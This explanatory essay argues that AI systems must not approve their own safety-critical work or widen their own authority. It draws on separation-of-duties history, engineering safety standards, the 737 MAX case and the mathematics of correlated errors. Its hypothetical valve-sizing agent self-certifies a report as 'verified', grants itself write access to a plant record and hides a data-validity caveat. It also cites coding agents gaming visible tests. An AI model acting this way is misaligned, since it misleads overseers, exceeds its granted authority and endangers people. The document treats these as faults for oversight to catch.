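# Barring AI systems from approving their own safety-critical work or widening their own authority

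## The rule and the terms it uses

Separation of duties is the division of a sensitive task so that no single party can both carry it out and approve it. Regulated engineering depends on it. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge does not give the calculation final approval, and a team that writes flight-control software has other people check it. The question of who should approve work now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because AI systems write engineering calculations, computer code and technical documents, and some also operate equipment or change the settings of live computer networks.

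For AI systems, the principle becomes a rule with three prohibitions that apply to safety-critical work, where an error could injure people or cause serious damage. The rule forbids self-approval, which means accepting a result as fit for safety use solely on the judgement of the system that produced it. It forbids a system from extending its own authority, which is the actions it may take and the data and tools it may use. It also forbids concealed uncertainty, so if there is reason to doubt a result, the system's output must show that doubt where the people relying on the result will see it.

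### One valve, three breaches

A pressure-relief valve keeps a vessel from bursting by opening to let fluid out when the pressure inside passes a set limit. The opening has to be large enough to carry the fluid away as fast as the pressure builds. Suppose a chemical company asks an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that can use software tools and take many steps without instruction, to size such a valve. The agent calculates the opening, writes the calculation report and marks it "verified". It also gives itself write access to the plant's configuration record, the controlled account of what equipment the plant contains and which approved documents describe it. The agent doesn't mention in the report that the fluid data were outside their validated range, the temperatures and pressures over which they had been tested.

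Marking the report "verified" is self-approval, even if the arithmetic is correct. Readers will take the word to mean that someone else checked the report, when only the agent did.

The write access is a separate wrong. Even if the agent had sized the valve perfectly and a human engineer had checked every line, the agent would still have gained a power over the plant's records that no one had granted. Any resulting harm may affect a different entry months later.

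Omitting the sentence about the fluid data counts as concealing uncertainty, and it can cause an honest reviewer to miss an error. For a gas leaving the valve at the speed of sound, the required area in the usual sizing formula is proportional to √Z, where Z is the compressibility factor, a measure of how far the gas departs from ideal behaviour. If the data put Z at 0.8 and the true value is 1.0, the calculated area is about a tenth too small, and a reviewer who repeats the arithmetic with the same data will get the same wrong answer.

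*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), which proposes a framework for admitting AI output into engineering work, states the point formally. Each unit of work has a set of possible inputs, I, and a declared valid-input domain, I<sub>valid</sub>, which is a subset of I. Every guarantee about the output holds only if the actual input is in I<sub>valid</sub>. Under this definition, the valve report carried no guarantee, and its readers had no way of knowing that.

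In Tan's own worked case, by contrast, the stress criteria did not pass, and the question went to an engineer for judgement. The case was a structural analysis, divided into 17 units of work, of part of a wing spar, the main beam of a wing. The computed stresses looked favourable, but the criteria did not pass because there was too little evidence of mesh convergence, meaning that the answer stops changing as the computer cuts the part into finer pieces. The study was small, and Tan claims neither certification nor structural safety for the spar, so it illustrates the practice without proving that it is worthwhile.

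The breaches also make each other worse. With write access, the agent can list the undersized valve as verified in the configuration record, and a maintenance engineer who looks it up in five years will find no inconsistency in the paperwork.

### Verification, validation, approval and certification

"Verified" means that a result has been checked and meets its written specification. For the valve, this means checking that the opening follows from the specified formula, flow rate and data. Validation is a separate check that the specified system does what its users and surroundings require. If the specification treats a blocked outlet pipe as the worst thing that can happen to the vessel, when a fire underneath it would be worse, the calculation could pass verification and still leave the vessel unprotected from the fire.

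Evidence from aviation suggests that this second kind of mistake is the more dangerous. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with critical software to describe the traditional safety process, in which developers validate the safety requirements and later verify the finished system against them. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a verification failure. They trace the failures to requirements validation, citing the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in one angle-of-attack sensor. If they are right, even a fully deserved "verified" on the valve report would leave open the harder question of whether the requirements were right.

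Approval is the decision, by someone entitled to make it, that a result may be used. It draws on verification and validation but differs from both, since a decision can be properly made and still be wrong. Tan writes that recorded human acceptance confers authority and does not establish correctness. Approval does make someone answerable for the outcome. A colleague who signs off a change can face questions, testify and suffer sanctions, as Dykstra (2026) observes in *Accountable partial understanding*, whereas an agent's "approval" makes no one responsible unless the surrounding organisation has arranged for someone to be.

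Certification is approval by a recognised body. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it does not certify software separately. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings, so the same code may be harmless in one aircraft and dangerous in another. By the same reasoning, a general certificate for the valve-sizing agent would give little assurance about this valve on this vessel.

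### AI that writes evidence and AI that acts

The rule applies differently to AI systems that produce engineering evidence and those that act inside a running system such as a plant, a vehicle or a network. Evidence here means calculations, code, test results, licence documents and anything else people rely on to decide whether something is safe. Dykstra gives an example of each kind of AI system. In the first, a coding agent finds a security flaw, writes a repair and submits it to a human reviewer, who has to approve it before it takes effect. In the second, a cyber-defence agent detects suspicious activity and itself changes the firewall rules or user permissions.

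People can take an hour or a month to examine the coding agent's work before using it, so the main dangers are that someone skips the examination or hides what the examiner needs to know. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a proposal for checking software that agents write, addresses both dangers. Under its principle of "no self-certification", nothing the building agent produces, including its own tests, counts as evidence by itself. The principle of "explicit residual uncertainty" requires the report to the human who decides on release to list what nobody verified. The paper's sample report, written for a service that handles users' documents, lists simultaneous retries across several copies of the service as unverified because the test environment did not model them.

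The cyber-defence agent leaves no such pause. By the time a reviewer reads about a firewall change, it has already happened. Approval therefore has to come beforehand and cover a class of actions, and the rule relies mostly on the limits on the agent's authority. The agent also has to disclose doubt through its actions, for instance by stopping or handing control to a person, because a line in a report is of little use to an operator who has only seconds to respond.

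An agent can change from one kind of system to the other. The valve agent began as a writer of evidence, but became a system that acts on the plant when it gave itself write access to the configuration record. An organisation that had planned its controls around reading the agent's reports would have had no controls for an agent that acts on the plant.

### From the treasury to flight software

Separation of duties began long ago as a way to control money. In *Discussant's Response to An Auditing Perspective of the Historical Development*, an accountant's commentary on the history of financial control, Anderson (1976) mentions a division of duties among the Pharaoh's scribes and describes the Roman arrangement in more detail. The Senate controlled public revenue and spending, censors could order payments, and quaestors handled the money. The English Exchequer, which Anderson dates to the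 reign of Henry I, kept three independent records and compared them at the end of each year. The rule for AI combines the two approaches by requiring a separate approver, as in Rome, and a separate source of evidence, as in England.

Modern public accounting keeps the Roman scheme almost unchanged. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for the US Congress, and its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells managers to consider separating authority over a transaction, custody of the asset and the accounting for it. The valve agent held rough equivalents of all three, since it approved the valve, controlled the record and wrote the report. GAO acknowledges that separation cannot absolutely prevent abuse, because two employees can collude. It also says that where an office is too small to separate the duties, its managers have to design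 other controls.

In computing, the idea is called separation of privilege, and it still influences the field. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975 as one of eight design principles for controlling access to data, and credited it to an observation Roger Needham had made two years earlier. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to get past it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command.

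The same paper contains the clearest early account of why self-extended authority needs a prohibition of its own. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a certain file, Saltzer and Schroeder write, it is not enough to look up whether O'Hara has access. One must also ask whether O'Hara can change the list of people who have access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on upwards. An administrator who had looked only at the valve agent's original permissions would have found nothing amiss. (Their vocabulary differs from today's in one respect that can mislead: in their glossary Saltzer and Schroeder use "certify" for checking that a protection mechanism is correct, which in the terms used here is closer to verification.)

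Independent verification and validation, or IV&V, applied separation to software to guard against honest mistakes by its makers. NASA's Space Shuttle programme adopted it partly because of the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. According to Marshall Space Flight Center's *Independent Verification and Validation of Embedded Software*, its purpose is to ensure that software follows its original specification, works satisfactorily in the mission's environment and does nothing unintended. The programme's managers planned to drop IV&V by October 1992. NASA asked the National Research Council to review that decision, and the Council noted that IV&V cost $3.2 million a year, out of about $100 million for developing and assuring the software as a whole. In 1993 NASA founded a permanent IV&V programme, which it describes as a direct result of recommendations from the Council and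 the Challenger inquiry. The Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) had to begin its discussion by defining terms, because definitions differed so much across industry.

Organizations first separated duties to prevent theft, and later to catch errors as well. The rule for AI therefore does not depend on believing that AI systems deceive. An agent with no tendency to mislead anyone can still size a valve wrongly and label the result "verified".

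### A rule assembled from parts

No single law or standard appears to state the whole rule for AI. Engineers and regulators have to assemble it from requirements on independence, change control and disclosure, which come from different sources and are not equally binding.

The rule's independence requirement comes from standards for critical software. Sion and April cite IEEE 1012 and the airborne-software standard DO-178C, which both call for some separation between developer and checker, depending on how much is at stake. Change control can have the force of law. For the storage of spent nuclear fuel, the *Design control* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires licensees to apply controls to design changes, including those made in the field, that are commensurate with the controls on the original design. Changes to the conditions of the licence need the regulator's prior approval.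 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality criteria for power plants also require measures to ensure that specifications, drawings and procedures correctly incorporate regulatory requirements. Provisions like these place duties on companies, and so apply to an AI system through the company that uses it.

Two research proposals directly state a duty of disclosure for AI systems. Sion and April propose a principle of explicit residual uncertainty. Dykstra includes "visible residual unknowns" among six conditions that an organisation must meet before it can claim to be accountable for a system it only partly understands. Neither proposal has the force of a regulation.

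Dykstra also gives a reason why combining the older requirements does not produce a rule for AI. Established security practice assumes that people direct the analysis and that the system being analyzed takes no part in it. An agent that writes the code, tests it, explains the test results and can change its own permissions violates that assumption in several ways. People who delegate to other people have also learned to recognize warnings such as hesitation or a plain "I don't know". According to Dykstra, current AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not their claims have a sound basis.

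### Devices that act without asking

The rule does not forbid automation. A reactor trip, the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measurement crosses a limit, acts without waiting for an operator, and an airbag has to inflate before the driver could respond. Both are acceptable because people had already chosen the limits, tested the mechanism and decided that it could act alone within a fixed operating envelope, the set of conditions and actions their approval covers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the protection envelopes of nuclear plants, which consist of constraints on pressure, temperature, flux and flow. An airbag controller that lowered its own firing threshold would break the rule even if the new threshold were better.

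Machines may also do much of the checking. GAO advises that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error. Tan argues that having humans review every AI contribution is cautious but a poor organising principle, since a repeatable automatic check is more appropriate for some work. Tan adds that a blanket policy of review does not by itself record what anyone checked or against which specification. In Tan's wing-spar case, a computer-aided design program written by an AI system entered the analysis only after passing 23 automatic checks set before the run. The rule requires that the AI system under examination not decide which checks are enough.

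The relief valve is itself an automatic safety device. A spring holds it closed until the pressure reaches a chosen level, and then it opens without anyone's approval. Nobody objects to this as long as someone other than whoever calculated the size of the opening has agreed that it is large enough.

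## How safety standards separate the maker from the checker

Safety standards specify how independent a checker must be from the maker. The second person who approves the size of a relief valve, for example, might be a teammate of the first or an inspector from another company. Most standards require more independence as the possible harm grows, but they differ on what counts as independence. It can mean a different person, manager, budget or method of calculation.

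### Person, department, organisation

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems acting correctly when something goes wrong. A typical example is a shutdown system that reads a pressure sensor and closes a feed valve. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, according to how much risk it must remove.

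Clause 8 of the standard's first part requires a functional safety assessment, which is more than an audit. An auditor checks that people followed their procedures, as Nunns, in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, explains, whereas an assessor has to judge whether the work achieves safety. The assessor can accept it, accept it on condition of repairs, or reject it. According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), many companies wrongly treat the assessment as a final inspection, when the standard expects several over the life of a project. (Nunns's employer, ABB, and Intertek both sell assessment services, so they have an interest in companies taking the clause seriously.)

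How independent the assessor must be depends on the SIL. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors, reproduces the standard's table, which comes to this:

| Independence of the assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Minimum | Minimum for a familiar design | Too little | Too little |
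| Independent department | No recommendation | Minimum for a novel or complex design | Minimum for a familiar design | Too little |
| Independent organisation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Minimum for a novel or complex design | Minimum |

An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation is separate "through management and other resources". A large manufacturer may have an internal safety body separate enough to qualify as an independent organisation, while a firm of six people may have to hire an outsider even for SIL 1. A company may also use less than the minimum level of independence if it records its reasons.

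At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the choice between two minimums depends on the project. The 61508 Association lists factors that favour the stricter one, including a lack of experience with similar designs, greater complexity, novel technology and extensive changes to the specification. These factors describe the system being built, so it is not obvious that any of them applies when a team uses an AI agent for the first time to write software for a shutdown system it knows well, even though the way of working is new.

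A second table covers phases such as hazard analysis, when engineers may not yet have set a SIL. In these phases, the required independence depends on how severe the consequences could be, from minor injury to a very large number of deaths.

All of this comes from the second edition, published in 2010. Voting on the first part of the third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The contents list of the draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), includes a new mandatory annex with separate independence tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. If the final version keeps this annex, a company will have to plan the separation of its everyday checkers as carefully as that of its assessor. The current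 consolidated edition of the machinery standard IEC 62061 also adds independence requirements for software verification and validation (IEC, 2026).

### The process industry's looser rule

Chemical plants and refineries usually work to IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to their needs. The edition in the current pack (IEC, 2026) dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017. It requires the assessment team to include at least one senior competent person from outside the project's design team. As Nunns points out, this requirement does not vary with the consequences or the SIL, and IEC 61511 is less rigid than IEC 61508 about departments and organisations, so a company has to decide at the start which standard it means to satisfy. For a SIL 3 shutdown function, IEC 61508 requires an assessor from at least another department, while IEC 61511 could allow a senior engineer from the same department who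 is not on the design team.

The difference may exist because IEC 61511 is for plant owners and system integrators, who mostly assemble devices that manufacturers have already had certified under IEC 61508. An outside body has therefore often examined the parts before the plant's own engineers begin, but it has not examined how those engineers put them together.

The process standard does specify when assessment must happen. Lundteigen's lecture notes for Norwegian engineering students, *Functional Safety* (2026), describe five stages. Stage 3, just before start-up, and stage 4, repeated during operation perhaps every five years, are mandatory. In *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, Derbyshire (2016) expected the then-new stage 4 requirement to have a major effect on plant operators, and noted that the UK regulator already looked for evidence of stage 3.

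An independent assessor checks less of the work than the name suggests. Lundteigen describes one or two people who prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site spot-checking the main documents and interviewing staff. Such an assessment could easily miss an opening that is a tenth too small, but it is better suited to finding that nobody did the checking. Nunns reports that many conditional acceptances result from clients never formally reviewing and approving key documents.

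### Railways, aircraft and cars

The 2011 railway software standard EN 50128 divides work among several roles, including designer, implementer, tester, verifier, validator and assessor, and specifies which of them one person may combine. At the two highest safety integrity levels, SIL 3 and SIL 4, whoever designed or wrote a component may not test it. The validator, who agrees or objects to the software's release, may not report to the project manager. At lower levels, one person may hold more of the roles. The assessor must be independent of the project and may come from the supplier's own staff only if the safety authority allows it. In 2023, EN 50716 replaced both EN 50128 and the separate standard for software on board trains, and it keeps this division into roles.

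The rule about the validator's manager takes the validator out of the project manager's line of command, leaving the validator free to object. Without this rule, a project manager with a delivery date could overrule a validator who found a fault, even though someone separate had checked the work.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets objectives such as showing that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. The objectives depend on the software's level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At level A, the developer must satisfy 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence". The figures are 18 out of 69 at level B, 5 out of 62 at level C and 2 out of 26 at level D. The independent objectives at levels C and D all concern quality assurance, where independence includes the authority to make developers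 correct problems. So a programmer may check whether her own code meets its requirements at level C, but someone else has to check it at level B.

Under DO-178C, verification is independent if someone other than the developer does it, or if a tool achieves the equivalent of that person's check. No other standard described here so explicitly allows software to act as the checker. Whether an AI system could fill that role depends on tool qualification, the evidence that a tool is reliable enough for a stated use.

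Car makers follow ISO 26262, whose 2018 edition grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. It calls its independent checks confirmation measures and sets four degrees of independence for them:

- **I0:** The check is advisable, and if the company does it, someone other than the author must carry it out.
- **I1:** The check is compulsory, and someone other than the author must carry it out.
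- **I2:** The checker must also come from outside the author's team and have a different immediate superior.
- **I3:** The checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

For the overall safety assessment, ISO 26262 specifies nothing at ASIL A, I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The review of the hazard analysis, however, needs I3 whatever the resulting ASIL. The hazard analysis sets the ASIL, so an engineer who underrated a hazard would otherwise also lower the scrutiny of that rating. This rule is the standard's strongest defence against the errors in requirements that Bloomfield and Rushby consider more dangerous than errors in code.

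### Budgets, tools and methods

IEEE 1012, the engineering institute IEEE's standard for verification and validation, divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence lets them choose what to examine and how, and report their findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so they can't end an unwelcome investigation by cutting its funds. An annex to the 2016 edition describes arrangements ranging from full independence of all three kinds, usual for the highest of the standard's four integrity levels, to checkers embedded in the development team.

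Technical independence extends to tools, so the checking team should use its own analysis tools where it can. If it has to share one with the developers, it should first test that tool for errors that could hide errors in the product. These precautions are evidently meant to keep a flaw in a shared program from misleading both teams.

Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets out eighteen quality criteria for nuclear plants. Criterion III, which governs design, requires verification by individuals or groups "other than those who performed the original design", although they may belong to the same organisation. They can use a design review, an alternate or simplified calculation, or a suitable test. The minimum separation is no greater than what IEC 61508 accepts at SIL 1, and it does not increase with the hazard. But the methods listed in Criterion III can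 reveal errors that the designer's own method cannot.

| Standard | Who must be separate from whom | For which activity | How the demand grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-1:2010 | Assessor from those who did the work | Functional safety assessment | From another person at SIL 1 to another organisation at SIL 4 |
| IEC 61511-1:2016, amended 2017 | At least one senior assessor from the design team | Functional safety assessment | Same requirement at every SIL |
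| EN 50128:2011 and EN 50716:2023 | Tester and validator from designer; assessor from project | Testing, verification, validation, assessment | Fewer combined roles at higher SILs; at SIL 3 and 4 the validator does not report to the project manager |
| DO-178C | Verifier from developer; quality assurance from the project it oversees | Selected verification and quality objectives | 2 independent objectives at level D, 5 at C, 18 at B, 30 at A |
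| ISO 26262-2:2018 | Checker from author, then from the author's team, then from the department | Confirmation reviews, audits and assessment | For assessment: none at ASIL A, I0 at B, I2 at C, I3 at D |
| IEEE 1012-2016 | Checking team from the developers, their managers and their budget | Verification and validation | Full independence usual at integrity level 4 |
| 10 CFR 50, Appendix B, Criterion III | Verifier from designer; same organisation allowed | Design verification | One minimum for all safety-related design; the effort varies with importance to safety |

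### The relief valve in a nuclear plant

A spring-loaded relief valve contains no electronics, so the standards for programmable systems do not cover the calculation of its opening. Criterion III would cover it if the vessel were in a US nuclear plant and the valve had a safety-related function. Under Appendix B, the company chooses the job titles and signature blocks, but a typical sequence runs as follows.

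1. A responsible engineer approves the design inputs: the vessel's pressure limit, the worst event the valve must handle, the required flow, and the fluid data with their valid range.
2. The originator calculates the opening, lists the assumptions and signs as preparer.
3. A design verifier who did not do the calculation chooses a method of checking it, records the result and signs as verifier.
4. A design manager with authority to release the calculation signs the approval.
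5. Under Criterion VI, on document control, authorised staff release the calculation, and the plant's configuration record changes to match.
6. Under Criterion X, an inspector who did not install the valve signs the inspection record. Later, under Criterion XVIII, auditors with no direct responsibility for the work examine whether the whole sequence took place.

In the earlier example, the agent performed steps 2 to 4 alone and gave itself the access for step 5. It also missed a problem that an engineer should have caught in step 1, because approving the fluid data would have required asking whether they covered the valve's actual temperature and pressure.

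The value of step 3 depends on the verifier's method. Repeating the arithmetic would only reproduce the undersized opening, but taking the compressibility factor from a second set of measurements, or ordering a flow test at realistic conditions, could expose the error. Any of these methods would satisfy the requirement that a different individual do the check.

Suppose the company now lets the agent do the calculation and asks a human engineer to look it over. If the engineer counts as the verifier, one person has done what used to take two, and no human is accountable for preparing the calculation. If the engineer adopts the calculation and signs as its preparer, the agent is the engineer's tool, and a second engineer still has to verify the work. The second reading preserves the purpose of the clause, but the first costs less, and a manager could defend it by pointing out that the engineer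 is someone "other than" whatever performed the design.

### What the clauses take for granted

The standards assume that makers and checkers are people or groups of people. The automation company ABB quotes the IEC 61511 clause requiring "persons, departments or organizations" to be competent for the activities for which they are accountable. The *Competency framework for independent safety assessors*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, defines an assessor's work as judging, separately from design, development and operating staff, whether the safety requirements are adequate and the system meets them. An employer can establish whether a person is competent to do that from qualifications, experience and past work, which carry over from year to year. But a supplier can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight, so the agent in use may not be the one that passed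 last month's trial.

The clauses also protect against particular human weaknesses. Intertek says the purpose of increasing independence is to protect better against self-confirmation bias. The rules on reporting lines and budgets deal with pressure, because an engineer worried about a promotion may let a fault pass. An AI agent has no such worry, but it does have instructions from whoever set it up. If that is the project team, the agent is more dependent on the project than any subordinate would be. ISO 26262 also tests whether two people share an immediate superior, which is not a useful test for two copies of a program.

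Suppose a design department uses an AI model to turn the written specification for a SIL 3 shutdown system of familiar design into control logic. An assessor in a separate department then gives the specification and the logic to the same model and asks whether they agree. Judged by the organisation chart, the assessment satisfies IEC 61508. Yet if the model misreads an ambiguous sentence about what should happen when a sensor fails, it may well misread it for both departments. Hiring an outside company would not help if that company used the same model.

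Human engineers have never been fully independent of one another either. They attend the same universities, use the same handbooks and run the same commercial software. Organisational independence has always been a stand-in for statistical independence, which means that the checker is no more likely to miss an error because the maker made it. It works tolerably well for people, since two engineers with the same degree still read a specification differently. When one model does both jobs, there is much less reason to expect a difference, and how much less has to be measured. IEEE 1012 comes closest to addressing this with its rule on shared tools. A company could apply that rule today by treating the model as a shared tool and testing whether it masks errors in its own work.

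Under Nunns's code of conduct, assessors should give advice only when it cannot compromise their independence, because an assessor who suggests a correction will later be judging their own idea. AI assistants routinely suggest corrections. Even a single assessor using one loses the separation between maker and checker within one conversation if they ask it to find the faults in a design, accept its repairs and then ask it whether the design is sound.

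Revisers of the standards have so far concentrated on AI inside the safety system. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI at all, because properties such as predictable behaviour and an explicit specification are hard to show for a trained model. The text is a little narrower. Its table of software architecture techniques marks AI for fault correction as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards, but a company can still use it if it justifies doing so. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the IET likewise finds a gap between AI methods and conventional safety standards, and expects engineers to bridge it with alternative safety arguments.

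The third edition will make some allowance for AI. Its draft scope, given in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts AI software into technology classes. The standard would cover class I, which engineers can develop and review by existing methods. It would cover class II only in combination with the extra requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the least tractable, the draft applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software. These classes determine whether a manufacturer may use a neural network in a shutdown system, but not whether two departments that share one model count as independent.

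### Delegated approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

The separation is weakest where a regulator lets the maker's own employees approve the maker's work, as the US has long done in aviation. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which selected Boeing employees make findings on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays and manages them. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these representatives itself and they reported directly to it. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had roughly 1,500 people working under the authorization, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45.

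Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, the flight-control function MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings.

The Department of Transportation's Inspector General later found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing staff early in the programme, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. These plans set out how the company will show that each part of the aircraft meets the rules. The delegated work came to include the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, with a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees at the horizontal tail. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and the new version could act on a single sensor's reading.

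The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers.

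The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report of September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of this, and none of them told the FAA. The report also describes a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These representatives were competent and formally separate from the designers, but they had no safe way to tell the regulator things their employer didn't want it to hear.

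Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act kept delegation but returned some of the delegated authority to the FAA. The FAA now has to approve each member of a manufacturer's delegated unit individually. Members may contact the FAA directly, and the company can face civil penalties if managers interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must itself validate the assumptions about human behavior in a system safety assessment before it can delegate the assessment's review.

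There is a serious case for keeping the delegation system. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that doing all the delegated work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Money alone would not be enough, because the people who best understand a new wing or engine tend to work for the company that designed it, and their knowledge will go out of date if a regulator hires them away. A special committee appointed by the Department of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the system was sound and worth improving.

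Defenders can also point out that direct approval failed in the same programme. FAA staff themselves agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual after Boeing employees misled them about how it worked. Their independence from Boeing did not help, because they had the wrong facts.

The argument from scarcity is strongest for routine findings, where a delegated engineer applies a settled method to a familiar part. It is much weaker for something like MCAS, which was new to the 737 and grew more powerful during certification. The same distinction would matter to a company that wanted an AI agent to approve engineering work on its behalf. The agent would add capacity, which regulators and design offices are short of. But Congress's protections for delegated staff shield a person's judgement from pressure by an employer, and an employer can change an agent's judgement without pressure, by rewriting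 its instructions.

Even human checkers are still not fully protected from retaliation. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. It also found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. The FAA has been gradually returning authority to Boeing. In 2019 it stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, the last approval before delivery. At the end of September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the weeks between.

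## Why a system's check of its own work is weak evidence

Rules about reporting lines and budgets don't address faults that the checker can't see. These faults are the more serious problem when an AI system checks its own work, because whatever led the system to make an error may also lead it to accept the error. A self-check still has some value, since a model that rereads its own calculation will catch some slips. For safety, it matters how reliable a pass is, and engineers have been measuring that since the 1980s, at first with programs written by people.

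### Three ways a self-check fails

Suppose an agent receives a specification and some tests, writes a program, adds its own tests and revises until everything passes. Sion and April distinguish three ways the passing result can mislead.

Tests can become the agent's target because passing them ends its work and so acts, in effect, as a reward. A finite list of tests covers only a small part of the possible inputs, so many more programs will pass the tests than will meet the specification. Sion and April cite research by Zhao and colleagues in which leading coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests on large tasks but failed hidden tests that combined several features. Some of the programs had memorised the test inputs. The size of this problem is the probability of passing the visible tests minus the probability of passing hidden tests drawn from the same specification.

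An agent can also repeat its own misreading of a specification in its test, even with no pressure to cheat. For example, a specification might require an alarm after three high readings within a minute, and the agent might take this to mean three in a row. It would write the program that way, then write a test to check that no alarm sounds when a normal reading falls between the high ones. The program would pass this test despite violating the specification.

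Finally, a system that checks its own work may test only the cases it considered. The agent's alarm might count correctly when the minute runs past midnight, but have no test for that case. If a later change to the clock routine breaks the count at midnight, every test will still pass.

Hiding some of the tests stops an agent from tailoring its work to them. But the hidden tests would expose the misread alarm only if their writer had read the specification separately. To catch the midnight case, the company needs a tester with different ideas about what could go wrong, who might well be a worse programmer than the agent.

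### The arithmetic of shared errors

Whether the error is a misreading or an omission, the check is weakest where the work is weakest. The mathematics of this comes from *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA study of N-version programming. In that method, several people separately write programs for the same task, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. The method was supposed to work because separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

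Eckhardt and Lee define θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so across all inputs the chance that both fail is the average of θ². If the programs failed independently, it would be the square of the average of θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input that can occur is equally hard, in which case it is zero. So if some inputs are harder than others, programs written by people who never speak to each other will still fail together more often than independence predicts.

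*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a maker and a checker. Its four-step derivation uses b(x), the chance that the maker errs on input x, and t(x), the chance that the checker misses the error if there is one.

1. On a given input, if the maker and checker act independently, an error escapes both with probability b(x)t(x).
2. Averaged over all inputs, the escape probability is E[bt].
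3. By definition, the covariance of b and t is Cov(b,t) = E[bt] − E[b]E[t].
4. So the escape probability is E[b]E[t] + Cov(b,t).

The product E[b]E[t] is the maker's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate. The covariance corrects this estimate. It is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same inputs, and negative when the checker tends to miss fewer errors on the inputs where the maker makes more.

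A small example shows how large the correction can be. Suppose nine inputs in ten are easy and one in ten is hard.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of an error, b | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.029 |
| Chance of missing it, t | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.105 |
| Chance that an error escapes, b × t | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.01245 |

Multiplying the two averages (0.029 × 0.105) gives an undetected error rate of about 0.305%. The true rate is 1.245%, about 4.1 times as high. In a million tasks, there would be 12,450 undetected errors, while the engineer had expected about 3,000.

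About 96% of the escapes come from the hard tenth of the inputs, so perfecting the checker on easy inputs would hardly help. A checker that missed 30% of errors everywhere would look nearly three times worse on average but would let through only 0.87%, because its miss rate would not rise on the inputs where the maker errs more often.

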